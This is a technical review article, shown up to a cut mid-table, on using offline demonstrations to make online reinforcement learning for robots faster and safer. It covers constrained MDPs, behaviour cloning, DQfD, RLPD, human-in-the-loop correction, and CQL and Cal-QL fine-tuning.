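# Learning from offline demonstrations to make online reinforcement learning safer and faster

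## Online reinforcement learning, its two costs, and what offline data can contain

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. The program is called the agent, and everything it acts on is called the environment. In online reinforcement learning, the agent learns while acting. It tries its current behaviour, records the results, adjusts and tries again. Much of the method's success has come in games and simulated control, where trials are easy to repeat and a crash breaks nothing. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) names two barriers to learning during deployment on physical systems. One is sample efficiency, because standard algorithms need a great many interactions with the environment. The other is safety, because any action may cause a disaster if the agent is unsure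 what its actions will do.

Offline data may lower both barriers. It consists of trajectories recorded before online learning starts. A trajectory is the sequence of situations, actions and, if logged, rewards from one run. A recording of a person or a trained agent performing a task, well or badly, is a demonstration. Anything learned or taken from offline data is a prior if it then shapes online behaviour.

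### How an online agent learns

At each step $t$ the agent observes a state $s_t$ (for a robot arm, the angles of its joints and the positions of the objects on the table) and picks an action $a_t$, such as a motor command. It then receives a reward $r_t$ and arrives in a new state $s_{t+1}$. Its rule for choosing is the policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, a probability distribution over actions for each state. The agent looks for a policy with a high expected discounted return:

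$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps contributes about 0.37.

Since rewards often arrive long after the actions that earned them, many agents also train a critic, or Q-function. $Q(s,a)$ is an estimate of the discounted return that follows if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then keeps to its policy. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out the standard loop that trains policy and critic together, the off-policy actor-critic:

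1. The agent acts with its current policy and stores each transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay buffer, where $s'$ is the state that followed.
2. It draws a random batch from the buffer and computes the Bellman target for each transition, $y = r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s')}[Q(s', a')]$. A gradient step then shrinks the squared gap $(Q(s,a) - y)^2$.
3. It draws states from the buffer, samples fresh actions for them from the current policy, and raises the probability of the actions that the critic rates above the policy's average in that state.
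4. It goes back to acting.

Suppose a transition brought no reward and the critic estimates a return of 10 from the next state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ the target is 9.9, so if the critic's current estimate is 8, the gradient step raises it. Repeated updates carry the value of a distant reward backwards one transition at a time. The loop is "off-policy" because the batch may contain transitions from much older versions of the policy. The same update works on transitions the agent didn't collect, so the batch can also include recorded data.

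### What trial and error costs

Suppose an agent must make ten correct binary choices in a row and gets a reward only at the end. An agent that chooses at random succeeds with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or once in 1,024 episodes on average (an episode is one run from start to finish). Until the first success, every reward is zero, so the critic cannot learn which actions are better. With twenty choices, the average rises above one million episodes. If the agent has a prior that picks the right option nine times in ten, it succeeds at the ten-choice task with probability $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, and needs about three episodes on average. Real tasks are usually more forgiving, with partial credit and several routes to success, but even an imperfect prior helps in the same way.

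The risk of a safety violation also grows with the number of steps. If every step carries an independent 1% risk of a violation, the chance of at least one in 100 steps is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%. If the random agent above continues after each violation, it takes an average of about 10,240 steps to reach its first success and commits about 102 violations along the way. The agent with the prior averages about 29 steps and 0.3 violations.

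The prior reduced the number of violations only because the agent needed fewer steps to learn. The risk per step is still 1%, so the agent will commit about 1,000 violations over its next 100,000 steps. A prior can even raise that risk. As Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) point out in *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a self-driving car may earn more reward by driving fast, which makes collisions more likely. An agent that copies fast drivers could learn sooner but crash more often per kilometre. Researchers therefore need to measure learning speed and violations separately.

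### Separating reward from safety

A designer could subtract a penalty from the reward for each accident, but then has to guess the exchange rate. If the penalty is too small, the agent accepts accidents as the price of speed; too large, and it may learn to stand still. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) avoids the guess by keeping a separate cost $c(s,a)$, positive when something unsafe happens, and a safety budget $d$:

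$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t \gamma^t c(s_t, a_t)\right] \le d$$

Keeping costs separate from reward also prevents the agent from making up for harm with a higher reward, according to *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026). On Safety Gym, a suite of simulated tasks with a separate cost signal, unconstrained agents earned high returns while violating the safety costs, according to the survey *Physical AI* (2026). The formulation is popular partly because it is convenient. The sum of costs has the same mathematical form as the return, so the theory and algorithms for value functions also apply to costs, as *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains.

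The constraint holds only on average, though. With an undiscounted budget of 1, a policy that commits no violations in 99 episodes and 100 in the hundredth stays within the limit. Discounting weakens the limit further, since a late violation counts for less than an early one. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers a stricter version that requires the accumulated cost to stay under the threshold in practically every run.

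Writers use "safe" for at least three different goals, and a method can reach one while missing the others.

A low final cost is the weakest of these safety requirements. Only the finished policy has to satisfy $J_c(\pi) \le d$, regardless of what happened during training. Many CMDP algorithms aim only for this and, as Vignola and colleagues note, may violate the constraint while learning, which is acceptable in a simulator.

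For an agent that learns on real hardware, the relevant goal is to keep violations low during training. The strict version requires every policy $\pi_n$ that the agent runs in episode $n$ to satisfy $J_c(\pi_n) \le d$, starting with the first episode. Wendl and colleagues accept low reward while the agent learns, but not poor safety. Experiments often use a looser measure, the total number of violations over the whole run.

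The most demanding goal is no violation at any state, which replaces the limit on the average with a limit on every step. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a robot that may release a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface. One wrong release is irreversible, even if the average is good. *FISAR* (2020) shows how to express this rule as a CMDP by setting the cost to 1 for any violation and 0 otherwise, with no discounting and a budget of zero. Because costs cannot be negative, episodes without violations cannot offset those with violations in the expected total. A method may achieve this only once training has converged, or throughout training as well.

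Keeping an agent safe throughout training is the difficult part. *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2023) states that no method can guarantee hard safety at every state during training without prior knowledge of the environment's dynamics. The weaker expected-cost constraint has the same problem, since, as Vignola and colleagues observe, nobody can certify any policy as safe without some assumption about how the environment behaves. For example, an agent that has never encountered an icy floor has no reason to slow down on one. Methods that aim for safety during training therefore tend to rely on strong assumptions, such as known dynamics or an initial safe controller, according to *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Recorded data is one of the few sources of such prior knowledge.

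### What the recordings hold

What an agent can get from offline data depends on what the recordings show. One data set often mixes several of these kinds.

| Kind of data | What it records | What an agent can learn from it | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert successes | Runs that complete the task well | A route that works and the actions along it | The way back after an error; where danger begins |
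| Mixed-quality logs | Good and bad runs, usually with rewards | Which recorded actions paid off, and pieces to recombine | The results of actions nobody tried |
| Unlabelled behaviour | States and actions, with no reward or task label | Which movements are common in a given state | Which movement serves the present task, and which does harm |
| Recoveries | Runs from a disrupted state back to the task | Actions that repair an error | Errors of a kind nobody recorded |
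| Failures | Runs that contain or end in a violation | The signs that precede a violation | What to do instead |

Most robot data sets are heavily skewed towards expert successes, and their makers often discard failed and near-failed runs, according to the survey *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026). This leaves gaps in what an agent can learn about safety from the data. If no expert drives near a cliff, for example, the recordings don't show the cliff, and an agent cannot tell from them whether the experts avoided the area because it was dangerous or because they had no reason to go there.

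*EgoRecovery* (Ge, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide the gap can be in a robot experiment. It trained policies to copy demonstrations of four tabletop tasks, such as stacking cubes, and tested each policy 20 times per task from normal starts and 20 times from failed configurations. With 50 successful robot demonstrations per task, the policy completed 37.5% of the runs from normal starts and none from failed ones. Adding 300 successes that people performed with their own hands raised completion from normal starts to 45%, but the policy still completed no runs from failed configurations. Adding 50 robot recoveries instead raised completion to 56.3% from normal starts and 52.5% from failed ones. The main comparison has no policy trained on 100 robot successes, so some of the gain from normal starts may be due to the extra robot data alone, but the rise from zero is much harder to explain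 that way. The failed test configurations belonged to the same families as the recorded recoveries, so the result is weak evidence about unfamiliar failures. The experiment measured task completion and did not count violations separately.

Recoveries are slower to collect than successes because an operator must first set up a failure. In the same study, operators recorded 49 robot recoveries an hour, compared with 62 successes. But larger collections now exist, such as *LIBERO-RECOVER* (2026), which contains 3,184 human recoveries from 413 failure scenarios.

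Logs of mixed quality are often easier to get, since earlier work produces them as a by-product. Levine and colleagues describe a grasping system that learned effective strategies from about 500,000 logged attempts, although further online training improved it considerably. They also explain that such logs can be more useful than their best run alone, because parts of different runs can be combined. In their example, a robot that has cooked one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers has most of what it needs to make a soup with onions and carrots. Even failed demonstrations can contain stretches worth keeping, if someone can identify them.

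Safety critics, which are models that predict risk, learn from recordings of failures. Outside a simulator, recording a crash requires a real crash. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) describes an alternative in which developers alter successful demonstrations inside a learned world model to produce synthetic failures with matching corrections, then filter out the physically implausible ones.

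### Copying the data, and drifting away from it

The simplest use of demonstrations is behaviour cloning: supervised training of a policy to reproduce the recorded actions. With a data set $\mathcal{D}$ of states and actions, it commonly solves

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_\pi \; -\sum_{(s,a) \in \mathcal{D}} \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Behavior cloning needs no reward and no trials, so training cannot cause an accident, but running the trained policy can. When the policy makes a small error, it reaches a state slightly unlike any in the data, where another error is more likely. The difference between the states and actions in the data and those the agent encounters is called distribution shift.

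Levine and colleagues bound the policy's expected number of mistakes over $H$ steps. If the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ on states like those in the data, this number can grow as $H^2\epsilon$, because an error can happen at any step and lead to mistakes at all the remaining ones. If an expert also labels the states that the policy itself reaches, as in the DAgger algorithm, the bound is only $H\epsilon$. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the two bounds are 10 mistakes and 0.1, ignoring a constant. Recovery demonstrations supply some of those labels in advance, but only for errors that someone anticipated and staged.

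The quadratic penalty is less general than researchers long believed. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that with the logarithmic loss above, the reward lost by cloning grows only in proportion to $H$, given a deterministic expert, a class of policies that includes the expert's, and one set of parameters shared across all time steps. If the total reward has a fixed range, the lost reward does not grow with $H$. Their tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game were consistent with these results. For experts who act partly at random, quadratic growth can still be unavoidable. The results also assume that the agent starts where the expert started, so they do not cover a robot that begins in a failed configuration, as in the experiment by Ge and colleagues.

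### Why a critic overrates what it has not seen

To do better than its data, an agent has to evaluate actions that the data does not contain, and the critic tends to overrate the ones the policy chooses. The Bellman target uses the critic's ratings of actions sampled from the current policy, and these ratings are guesses when the actions are not in the data. Suppose a state has ten unrecorded actions, each truly worth 0, and the critic's rating of each is independently off by $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance. Each error is zero on average, but the policy moves towards the highest rating, and the chance that at least one of the ten ratings is too high is 1,023 in 1,024. The agent therefore nearly always ends up with an overrated action, and the Bellman target then carries the overestimate back to earlier states.

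An online agent that overrates an action can correct the error by trying the action and seeing that it does worse than predicted. An agent that trains only on a fixed data set can't do this, so its errors build up. Levine and colleagues trained a standard actor-critic method on recorded data from a simulated running robot, and the policy's real return first rose and then fell sharply during training. More data did not generally prevent the drop, so it differs from ordinary overfitting. One remedy is a conservative critic, which is trained to give low ratings to actions that are not in the data. Broader data also helps, and researchers have formal measures of its coverage, meaning how well it includes the states and actions that a good policy would visit.

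Online correction can be unsafe because the agent discovers that it overrated an action by taking it, and if the action is dangerous, the agent commits a safety violation. An agent can thus start from good data, learn quickly, and still have accidents in exactly the situations the data did not cover. Any method for using offline data should therefore be judged both on whether the data reduces the number of interactions needed and on whether it prevents violations while the agent is learning.

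## Training on demonstration transitions alongside online experience

The most direct way to use recorded data is to add the recorded transitions to the training batches of an otherwise unchanged online algorithm, which off-policy learning allows. The recordings must include actions and rewards as well as states, but a developer can often add the rewards afterwards by marking the step at which each run succeeded.

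In the ten-choice task described earlier, a single demonstration contains the rewarded final step, so the critic can learn to rate the demonstrated route highly before the agent has completed it. The demonstration doesn't show any actions off that route, so the critic's values for them are still guesses, and much of the design work in these methods aims to limit the harm from those guesses.

### From Atari games to a robot arm

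Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, built an early version, DQfD, for Atari games. The agent has no separate policy. It plays the action that its critic rates highest, apart from 1% random moves. A person played each of 42 games between 3 and 12 times, which gave 5,574 to 75,472 transitions per game, and training began with 750,000 batches from these recordings alone. Bellman updates alone would have spread overestimates of unrecorded actions, so DQfD adds a margin loss:

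$$J_E(Q) = \max_a\left[Q(s,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\right] - Q(s, a_E)$$

Here $a_E$ is the demonstrator's action, and the margin $\ell$ is 0 for that action and 0.8 for any other. If the critic's value is 5 for the demonstrator's action and 4.6 for another action, the loss is $(4.6 + 0.8) - 5 = 0.4$, and training widens the gap between the two values until it reaches 0.8.

Once the agent starts playing, its new transitions overwrite its own oldest ones in the replay buffer but never the demonstrations. Training samples transitions with large Bellman errors more often and gives demonstrations extra priority. With the published settings, a demonstration transition for which the critic has zero Bellman error is sampled about 16 times as often as one of the agent's own transitions with zero error.

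DQfD outscored a comparable agent without demonstrations over the first million steps in 41 of the 42 games, and the other agent needed 83 million steps on average to catch up. DQfD eventually beat the best human demonstration in 14 games. On two games, Hester and colleagues tested simpler methods that put demonstrations into the buffer without a supervised loss, and these did much worse.

*Leveraging Demonstrations for Deep Reinforcement Learning on Robotics Problems with Sparse Rewards* (Vecerik, Hester and colleagues, 2017) extended the idea to continuous motor commands. Its method, DDPG from Demonstrations, uses the demonstrations through the replay buffer, without an imitation loss. It makes 40 gradient updates per environment step so that the critic learns more from each transition. For each task, a person recorded 100 short demonstrations in 10 to 15 minutes by guiding a robot arm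 by the wrist. In a simulated clip-insertion task with a reward only at the end, the agent could learn from a single demonstration, and the benefit of adding more levelled off between 50 and 100. Trained agents usually needed a quarter to half as many steps as the demonstrator. On a physical arm, the method also learned faster than plain DDPG with a hand-tuned reward, although that result comes from two runs.

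### RLPD and the half-and-half batch

In both of these methods, prediction errors determine how many demonstrations enter a batch. Ball, Smith and colleagues (2023) replaced this with a fixed rule in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data*. Their method, RLPD (reinforcement learning with prior data), keeps the demonstrations in a separate buffer and takes half of every batch from it, which they call symmetric sampling.

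The rule matters most when the two buffers differ greatly in size. Suppose an agent has 5,000 demonstration transitions and has collected 500,000 of its own. If it draws a batch of 256 uniformly from the merged data, the expected number of demonstrations is

$$256 \times \frac{5{,}000}{505{,}000} \approx 2.5$$

Symmetric sampling puts 128 demonstration transitions in every batch, about 50 times as many as uniform sampling would. It also helps when recorded transitions far outnumber new ones. With a million recorded transitions and 10,000 new ones, uniform sampling would include only about 2.5 online transitions per batch, and the critic would be slow to learn from the agent's own mistakes. Lee, Seo and colleagues describe this problem in *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021). On a simulated running robot, uniform sampling kept training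 stable at first but limited the final performance. They trained an extra network to estimate how closely each recorded transition resembles current online experience, and sampled the closest ones more often. Symmetric sampling is cruder but needs no extra network.

RLPD does no pre-training. It starts with a random policy, ten randomly initialised critics and an empty online buffer, and then repeats these steps:

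1. The agent takes one action with its current policy and stores the transition in the online buffer.
2. It draws 128 transitions from the online buffer and 128 from the recordings.
3. It computes a Bellman target for each transition. The value of the next state comes from slowly updated copies of the critics: either one picked at random or the lower rating of two, depending on the task.
4. It moves all ten critics towards that target.
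5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has made 20 critic updates, each with a fresh batch.
6. It updates the policy once, towards actions that the ten critics rate highly on average, with a bonus for keeping some randomness.

The twenty batches used at each environment step contain 2,560 demonstration draws. With 5,000 demonstration transitions, each one is drawn about once every two steps. This reuse is how RLPD gets so much out of a small data set, but it also makes a critic prone to overfitting. Ten critics help because they start from different random weights, so they are less likely to make the same errors.

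The remaining ingredient is layer normalisation, which rescales the outputs of a network layer to a standard size. In the critic it limits the values that the network can assign to unfamiliar actions. If $\psi(s,a)$ is the normalised output of the last hidden layer and $w$ the final layer's weights, then

$$|Q(s,a)| = |w^\top \text{relu}(\psi(s,a))| \le \|w\|\,\|\psi(s,a)\|$$

and normalisation fixes the size of $\psi$. No action, however strange, can get a rating above $\|w\|$ times a constant. Without the limit, ratings may grow without bound away from the data. The limit does not make a rating correct, and $w$ itself changes during training. An untried action can still look better than it is, and the policy is free to try it. That was deliberate: Ball and colleagues wanted to stop runaway values without discouraging exploration.

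RLPD was tested in 2023 on 21 simulated tasks, with ten random seeds each. In three tasks, a robot hand spins a pen, opens a door or moves a ball. In six, a four-legged robot has to find its way through a maze, with only suboptimal recordings to learn from. The other twelve are locomotion tasks. RLPD matched or beat the best earlier method in each group. On the door task it reached 2.5 times the best published score, and it solved all six mazes in less than a third of the interactions that earlier methods used. The earlier methods performed better at first because their policies were pre-trained, but RLPD caught up after roughly 10,000 online steps. The locomotion results are weaker evidence of the data's value, because agents without any recordings also solve those tasks fairly quickly.

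The ablations, in which the researchers removed or changed one ingredient at a time, give a more useful picture of what is doing the work:

- Layer normalisation mattered most when data was scarce. With only the 22 expert human demonstrations from the robot-hand data, RLPD still beat earlier methods. Without normalisation it made no progress on any of the three tasks. With the full data, normalisation slightly lowered the average on the ball task.
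- The share of recorded data mattered less than one might expect. Half was the best compromise, and a quarter gave slightly better final performance on one walking task but slower and less consistent learning where rewards were sparse.
- Loading a large amount of mediocre data into a single buffer helped early on but held back the final result, which fits the arithmetic above.
- Taking the lower of two critic ratings, a standard safeguard against overestimation, hurt performance in the largest maze and on a humanoid walking task.

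RLPD is simple, but developers still have to tune it to the task. They also need a setting where frequent updates are practical, although in the mazes the method remained effective with a single update per step as long as it kept layer normalisation.

### Adding an imitation loss

Symmetric sampling gives the critic better data, but it doesn't directly push the policy towards the recorded actions. An auxiliary imitation loss does. Bhatt, Chou and Atanasov (2026), in *Rainbow-DemoRL*, describe it as a behaviour-cloning term added to the actor's ordinary loss, and in their simulated comparison it improved sample efficiency less than sampling from the recordings did. For a policy that outputs a single action, and with a weight $\lambda$, the combined loss is

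$$L(\pi) = -\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[Q(s, \pi(s))\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\|\pi(s) - a\|^2\right]$$

The first term favours actions with high critic values, and the second penalises distance from the demonstrator's action. For a policy that outputs a probability distribution, $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ replaces the squared distance.

Adding an imitation loss can make a large difference on long tasks. In *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations* (2017), an agent with demonstrations in its buffer but no imitation loss took about twice as long to learn to stack three blocks as an agent with the loss, and it never succeeded at longer tasks. With four blocks to stack, it learned to place one more and then stopped. Reaching higher might have knocked over blocks that were already earning reward, and the imitation loss pushed the policy to keep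 stacking. Stopping was the cautious choice, though. Knocking over blocks does little harm, but the same loss would also push a robot to repeat a dangerous movement if the demonstrator had made it.

If the agent is to surpass the demonstrator, the weight $\lambda$ generally has to fall. A small example shows why. Suppose that in some state the best action is $a^*$, the critic's rating is exactly $-(a - a^*)^2$, and the demonstrator chose $a_D$. The policy then minimises $(a - a^*)^2 + \lambda (a - a_D)^2$, and the solution is

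$$a = \frac{a^* + \lambda a_D}{1 + \lambda}$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the policy stops halfway between the demonstrator's action and the best action, $a^*$, even with a perfect critic. With $\lambda = 0.1$, it covers 91% of the distance, and it reaches $a^*$ only as $\lambda$ goes to zero. The pull toward the demonstrator's action is useful early in training, when the critic's ratings are mostly noise, so a common approach is to start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it.

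DQfD kept its margin loss at full weight throughout training and still beat the best demonstration in 14 games. A likely reason is that the loss applied only to recorded states, and the agent soon reaches others during a game. *SCAPE* (2021) points out that there is no general rule for how fast to lower the weight. An alternative is the Q-filter, which applies the imitation loss only where the critic rates the demonstrator's action above the policy's own. It can discard bad demonstrations one action at a time, but it depends on the critic's accuracy, and according to *SCAPE* the abrupt switching tends to make the gradients oscillate and can keep the policy from converging.

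### Human corrections on real robots

In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) applied RLPD to physical robot arms. Their system, HIL-SERL, adds a person who corrects the robot during training.

An operator first steers the robot through the task to collect about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of other situations. These images train a classifier that gives a positive reward when the task is complete and zero otherwise. The operator then records 20 to 30 demonstrations, and online training begins. Whenever the robot gets stuck or is heading toward failure, the operator takes over with a hand-held controller, then returns control. Corrections go into both the demonstration and online buffers, while the robot's own transitions go only into the online one. Half of every batch therefore still comes from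 people, but a growing share of that half shows what to do in the states where this policy fails. The staged recoveries discussed earlier had a similar purpose but required someone to guess the failures in advance.

The tasks included inserting memory cards, assembling a shelf and fitting a timing belt with two arms. Most took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, but the timing belt took 6. The final policies succeeded in all 100 test trials on each individual task, which is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. Policies trained by imitation, in most cases with a matched amount of human data, succeeded 49.7% of the time on average and took 9.6 seconds per run, compared with 5.4 seconds for the final policies.

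Three of the tasks show how much the corrections contributed:

| Training set-up | Memory card | Car dashboard | Flipping an object in a pan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No demonstrations or corrections | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 200 demonstrations, no corrections | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| 200 demonstrations and a pull towards the demonstrated actions (DAPG) | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| Full HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |

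Demonstrations alone were enough for flipping, a short, fast movement that operators can hardly correct. But even roughly ten times the usual number of demonstrations was not enough for the dashboard task, where two arms must line up several pins at once. For tasks like this, the source of the human data seems to matter more than the amount.

Several later systems build on this one. Some use human corrections to fine-tune vision-language-action models, which are large pre-trained models that turn images and instructions into robot actions. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) lists two, ConRFT and HAPO. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReF-HIL*, changed how the critic and the policy use the human data. They first train a separate model on successful human experience. For each state, it supplies a reference action and an estimate of its value. Training then penalizes the online critic for rating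 the reference action below that estimate, but not for rating it higher. This gives the critic sensible values for the early steps of a long task before the robot can finish it.

The second change removes the usual imitation penalty. ReF-HIL learns which actions lie close to what people did in each state. Inside this region, which the developers call a fence, the policy follows the critic freely. Outside it, the critic's rating is replaced by one that is always below the reference action's and falls with distance:

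$$Q(s,a) = B(s) - \left(c + \|a - a_{\text{ref}}\|^2\right)$$

where $B(s)$ is the value of the reference action $a_{\text{ref}}$ and $c$ is a small step cost. An unfamiliar action therefore can't win because of an inflated guess.

With 20 demonstrations per task, ReF-HIL reached 90% success without help after 18 to 63 minutes of active training on five tasks, including unscrewing a cap and routing two cables. Final success rates were 91.7% to 100%. To test the argument about imitation weights, the team added a constant penalty inside the fence on the cable task. Success was 45% after about 70 minutes, compared with 90% without the penalty. The reference policy that the penalty pulled towards succeeded 65% of the time by itself. Each variant had only one training run, so the size of the gap is uncertain. The fence also doesn't always help, since success at assembling gears rose from 95% to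 100% without it.

In the same experiments, HIL-SERL succeeded in only 0% to 16.7% of trials, which is hard to reconcile with its perfect scores elsewhere. The tasks, robot and operators were different, and the ReF-HIL team had adapted the public code. HIL-SERL's developers had also trained it for 1 to 2.5 hours on most tasks, so a shorter comparison favours a method built to learn quickly. The results are good evidence that ReF-HIL learns fast and weaker evidence that HIL-SERL fails, though they do suggest that HIL-SERL's success depends a lot on the set-up.

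### What protects the robot during training

None of these algorithms has a separate safety cost or safety budget. Demonstrations may still reduce accidents indirectly by shortening training and reducing random actions, but the experiments above measured scores, success rates and speed, not the number of safety violations with and without demonstrations.

On real robots, the protection comes from outside the learning algorithm. For tasks with contact, HIL-SERL sends its commands through a low-level controller that lets the arm yield when it touches something and limits how far a command can push it. Luo, Xu and colleagues wanted this controller to make it safe for the agent to explore with random actions. They report that training did not damage the delicate computer parts, though much of the credit may belong to the controller and the operator.

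An operator can also react too slowly. ReF-HIL's policy issues ten commands a second, so the robot receives about five more before a person with a half-second reaction time can intervene. HIL-SERL used no live corrections for a task in which the robot whips a block out of a Jenga tower, because they were impractical. The human safeguard is thus weakest for fast movements, which leave the least time to prevent damage. The intervention rate reported for both systems does not measure violations, since operators also step in when a robot is merely stuck.

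Rescues can make a critic overvalue the dangerous moves that prompted them. Suppose the robot makes a dangerous move, and the operator takes over and completes the task 20 steps later for a reward of 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the recorded return from the dangerous move is 0.82, although the robot alone might have crashed. A critic trained directly on such returns would rate the move highly. HIL-SERL's critic is less prone to this error because its targets use the policy's own next action rather than the operator's. HIL-SERL's developers still warn against repeated long interventions that end in success, which they found inflate the critic's values and destabilise training.

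ReF-HIL lowers the ratings of up to ten of the robot's actions before each intervention and lets operators mark a state as unrecoverable, which gives it the value of a run that never succeeds. Both are closer to a safety signal than anything in RLPD or HIL-SERL, but they affect the same value as the task reward, so a high enough expected reward can outweigh them. They also cover only the mistakes that an operator noticed.

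## Starting from or consulting a policy learned offline

RLPD trains on recordings from the first update onward, but its policy starts out random, so the agent behaves badly at first however good the recordings are. A developer can shorten this phase by training networks on the recordings before the agent acts. The online agent can then start from those networks and fine-tune them, or the trained policy can stay fixed and propose actions while a separate policy learns online.

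The performance of a policy trained offline often drops as soon as online fine-tuning begins, sometimes to almost nothing, mainly because of the critic.

### How offline training pushes values too low

To stop the critic from overrating unrecorded actions, conservative Q-learning, or CQL, uses a penalty. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, added it to the critic's usual loss:

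$$\min_Q\; \alpha\left(\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\right]$$

Inside the large brackets, the first term lowers the ratings of actions the current policy would choose, and the second raises the ratings of recorded actions. The weight $\alpha$ sets the strength of both. The last term is the squared gap to the Bellman target $y$.

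A single state shows how large the effect can be. Let $\beta(a)$ be the share of the recordings in that state that contain action $a$. If the critic can set each rating separately, the loss is smallest at

$$Q(a) = y(a) - \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)} - 1\right)$$

Suppose there are two actions and $\alpha = 1$. The first action makes up 10% of the data, but the policy picks it with probability 0.6, so its rating ends up 5 below the target. The second makes up 90% of the data, and the policy picks it with probability 0.4, so its rating ends up about 0.6 above the target. Averaged over the policy's choices, the critic's ratings are about 2.8 below the target. If the policy picked each action as often as it appears in the data, the penalty would not change the ratings.

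Kumar and colleagues proved that, with a large enough $\alpha$, the policy's estimated value stays below its true value, although individual actions can still be overrated. They also analysed a harsher penalty without the upward push, which keeps every action's estimated value below its true value but makes the estimates lower than necessary. On many benchmarks, CQL policies earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods.

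The underestimates also accumulate, because each Bellman target contains the critic's rating of the next state, which the penalty has already lowered. If the penalty subtracts 0.25 at every step and $\gamma = 0.99$, the total underestimate over a long run approaches $0.25/(1-0.99) = 25$. An action truly worth 5 then gets a rating of $-20$.

### Why a good policy gets worse

Low ratings do little harm while the agent trains only on recordings. If the critic rates every action in a state 25 points too low, the best action still has the highest rating. New experience disrupts this ranking because it corrects some ratings before others.

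Suppose the pre-trained policy takes the good action, which is worth 5 but has a rating of $-20$. While exploring, the agent tries another action, which is worth only 1 and has a rating of $-22$. Assume the episode ends there, so the Bellman target is just the observed reward of 1. A few updates move the new action's rating towards 1. Once it passes $-20$, the worse action has the highest rating, so the policy shifts towards it and the agent's real return falls from 5 towards 1. The policy will return to the good action only after further updates raise that action's rating above 1.

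*Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) reports this pattern on a simulated task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object. CQL's success rate fell when fine-tuning began, then recovered as the critic's values rose to their true range. Three other offline methods, which hold the policy closer to the recorded actions, started at about the same level and avoided a similar collapse, but they improved slowly.

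Pessimism isn't the only cause, and removing it can make things worse. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each of several policies that CQL had trained for a simulated running robot twice, once with its pessimistic critic and once with a critic trained without the penalty. When the policies had been trained on recordings of skilled or moderately skilled behaviour, fine-tuning without pessimism lost the good starting policy, and the average return at one point fell to zero. The critic had overrated unfamiliar actions in states that the recordings did not cover. With recordings of random behaviour, which include a wide range of actions, the two critics did about equally well.

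In another experiment by Lee and colleagues, the average return fell from about 4,500 to below 3,000 when the agent trained on new experience alone, even though its critic was pessimistic. They therefore averaged the critics of several separately trained CQL agents, so that one critic's mistakenly high rating carries less weight, and kept relevant recordings in the training batches.

A critic can thus damage a policy by underestimating the value of its old actions or overestimating the value of new ones. Training should keep the critic pessimistic enough to discourage unfamiliar actions without pushing its estimates for familiar ones below their true values.

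### Cal-QL puts a floor under the penalty

Nakamoto and colleagues addressed the underrating with a change of one line. Their method, calibrated Q-learning or Cal-QL, replaces the penalty in CQL with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,a\sim\pi}\left[\max\left(Q(s,a),\,V^{\mu}(s)\right)\right] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\mathcal{D}}[Q(s,a)]$$

Here $V^{\mu}(s)$ is the demonstrator's return from state $s$ onwards. It can usually be estimated without extra training by summing the discounted rewards from $s$ to the end of the recorded run. Once the critic's rating drops below this value, lowering it further no longer reduces the loss.

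In the example above, suppose the demonstrator's return from that state was 3. The penalty now stops lowering the good action's rating once it reaches 3. If the agent tries the new action and learns that it is worth only 1, the policy still prefers the good action. This floor protects less when the demonstrator is poor. If the demonstrator's return was 0, the good action's rating may also be near 0, and the agent will still prefer the new action for a while. The policy may then get worse than it was after offline training, but in principle it should not switch to actions that do worse than the demonstrator. A neural network cannot guarantee this in every state, and Nakamoto and colleagues claim only that the floor held on average over the recorded states.

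Cal-QL was tested on 11 simulated tasks, including mazes, a kitchen and a robot hand. The scores below are averages on a scale where 100 is the highest possible return. Regret is the average shortfall from the best possible performance throughout fine-tuning, from 0 (none) to 1 (total), so it includes the return lost during a temporary drop.

| Method | Score before fine-tuning | Score after | Regret |
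|---|---|---|---|
| CQL throughout | 42 | 71 | 0.41 |
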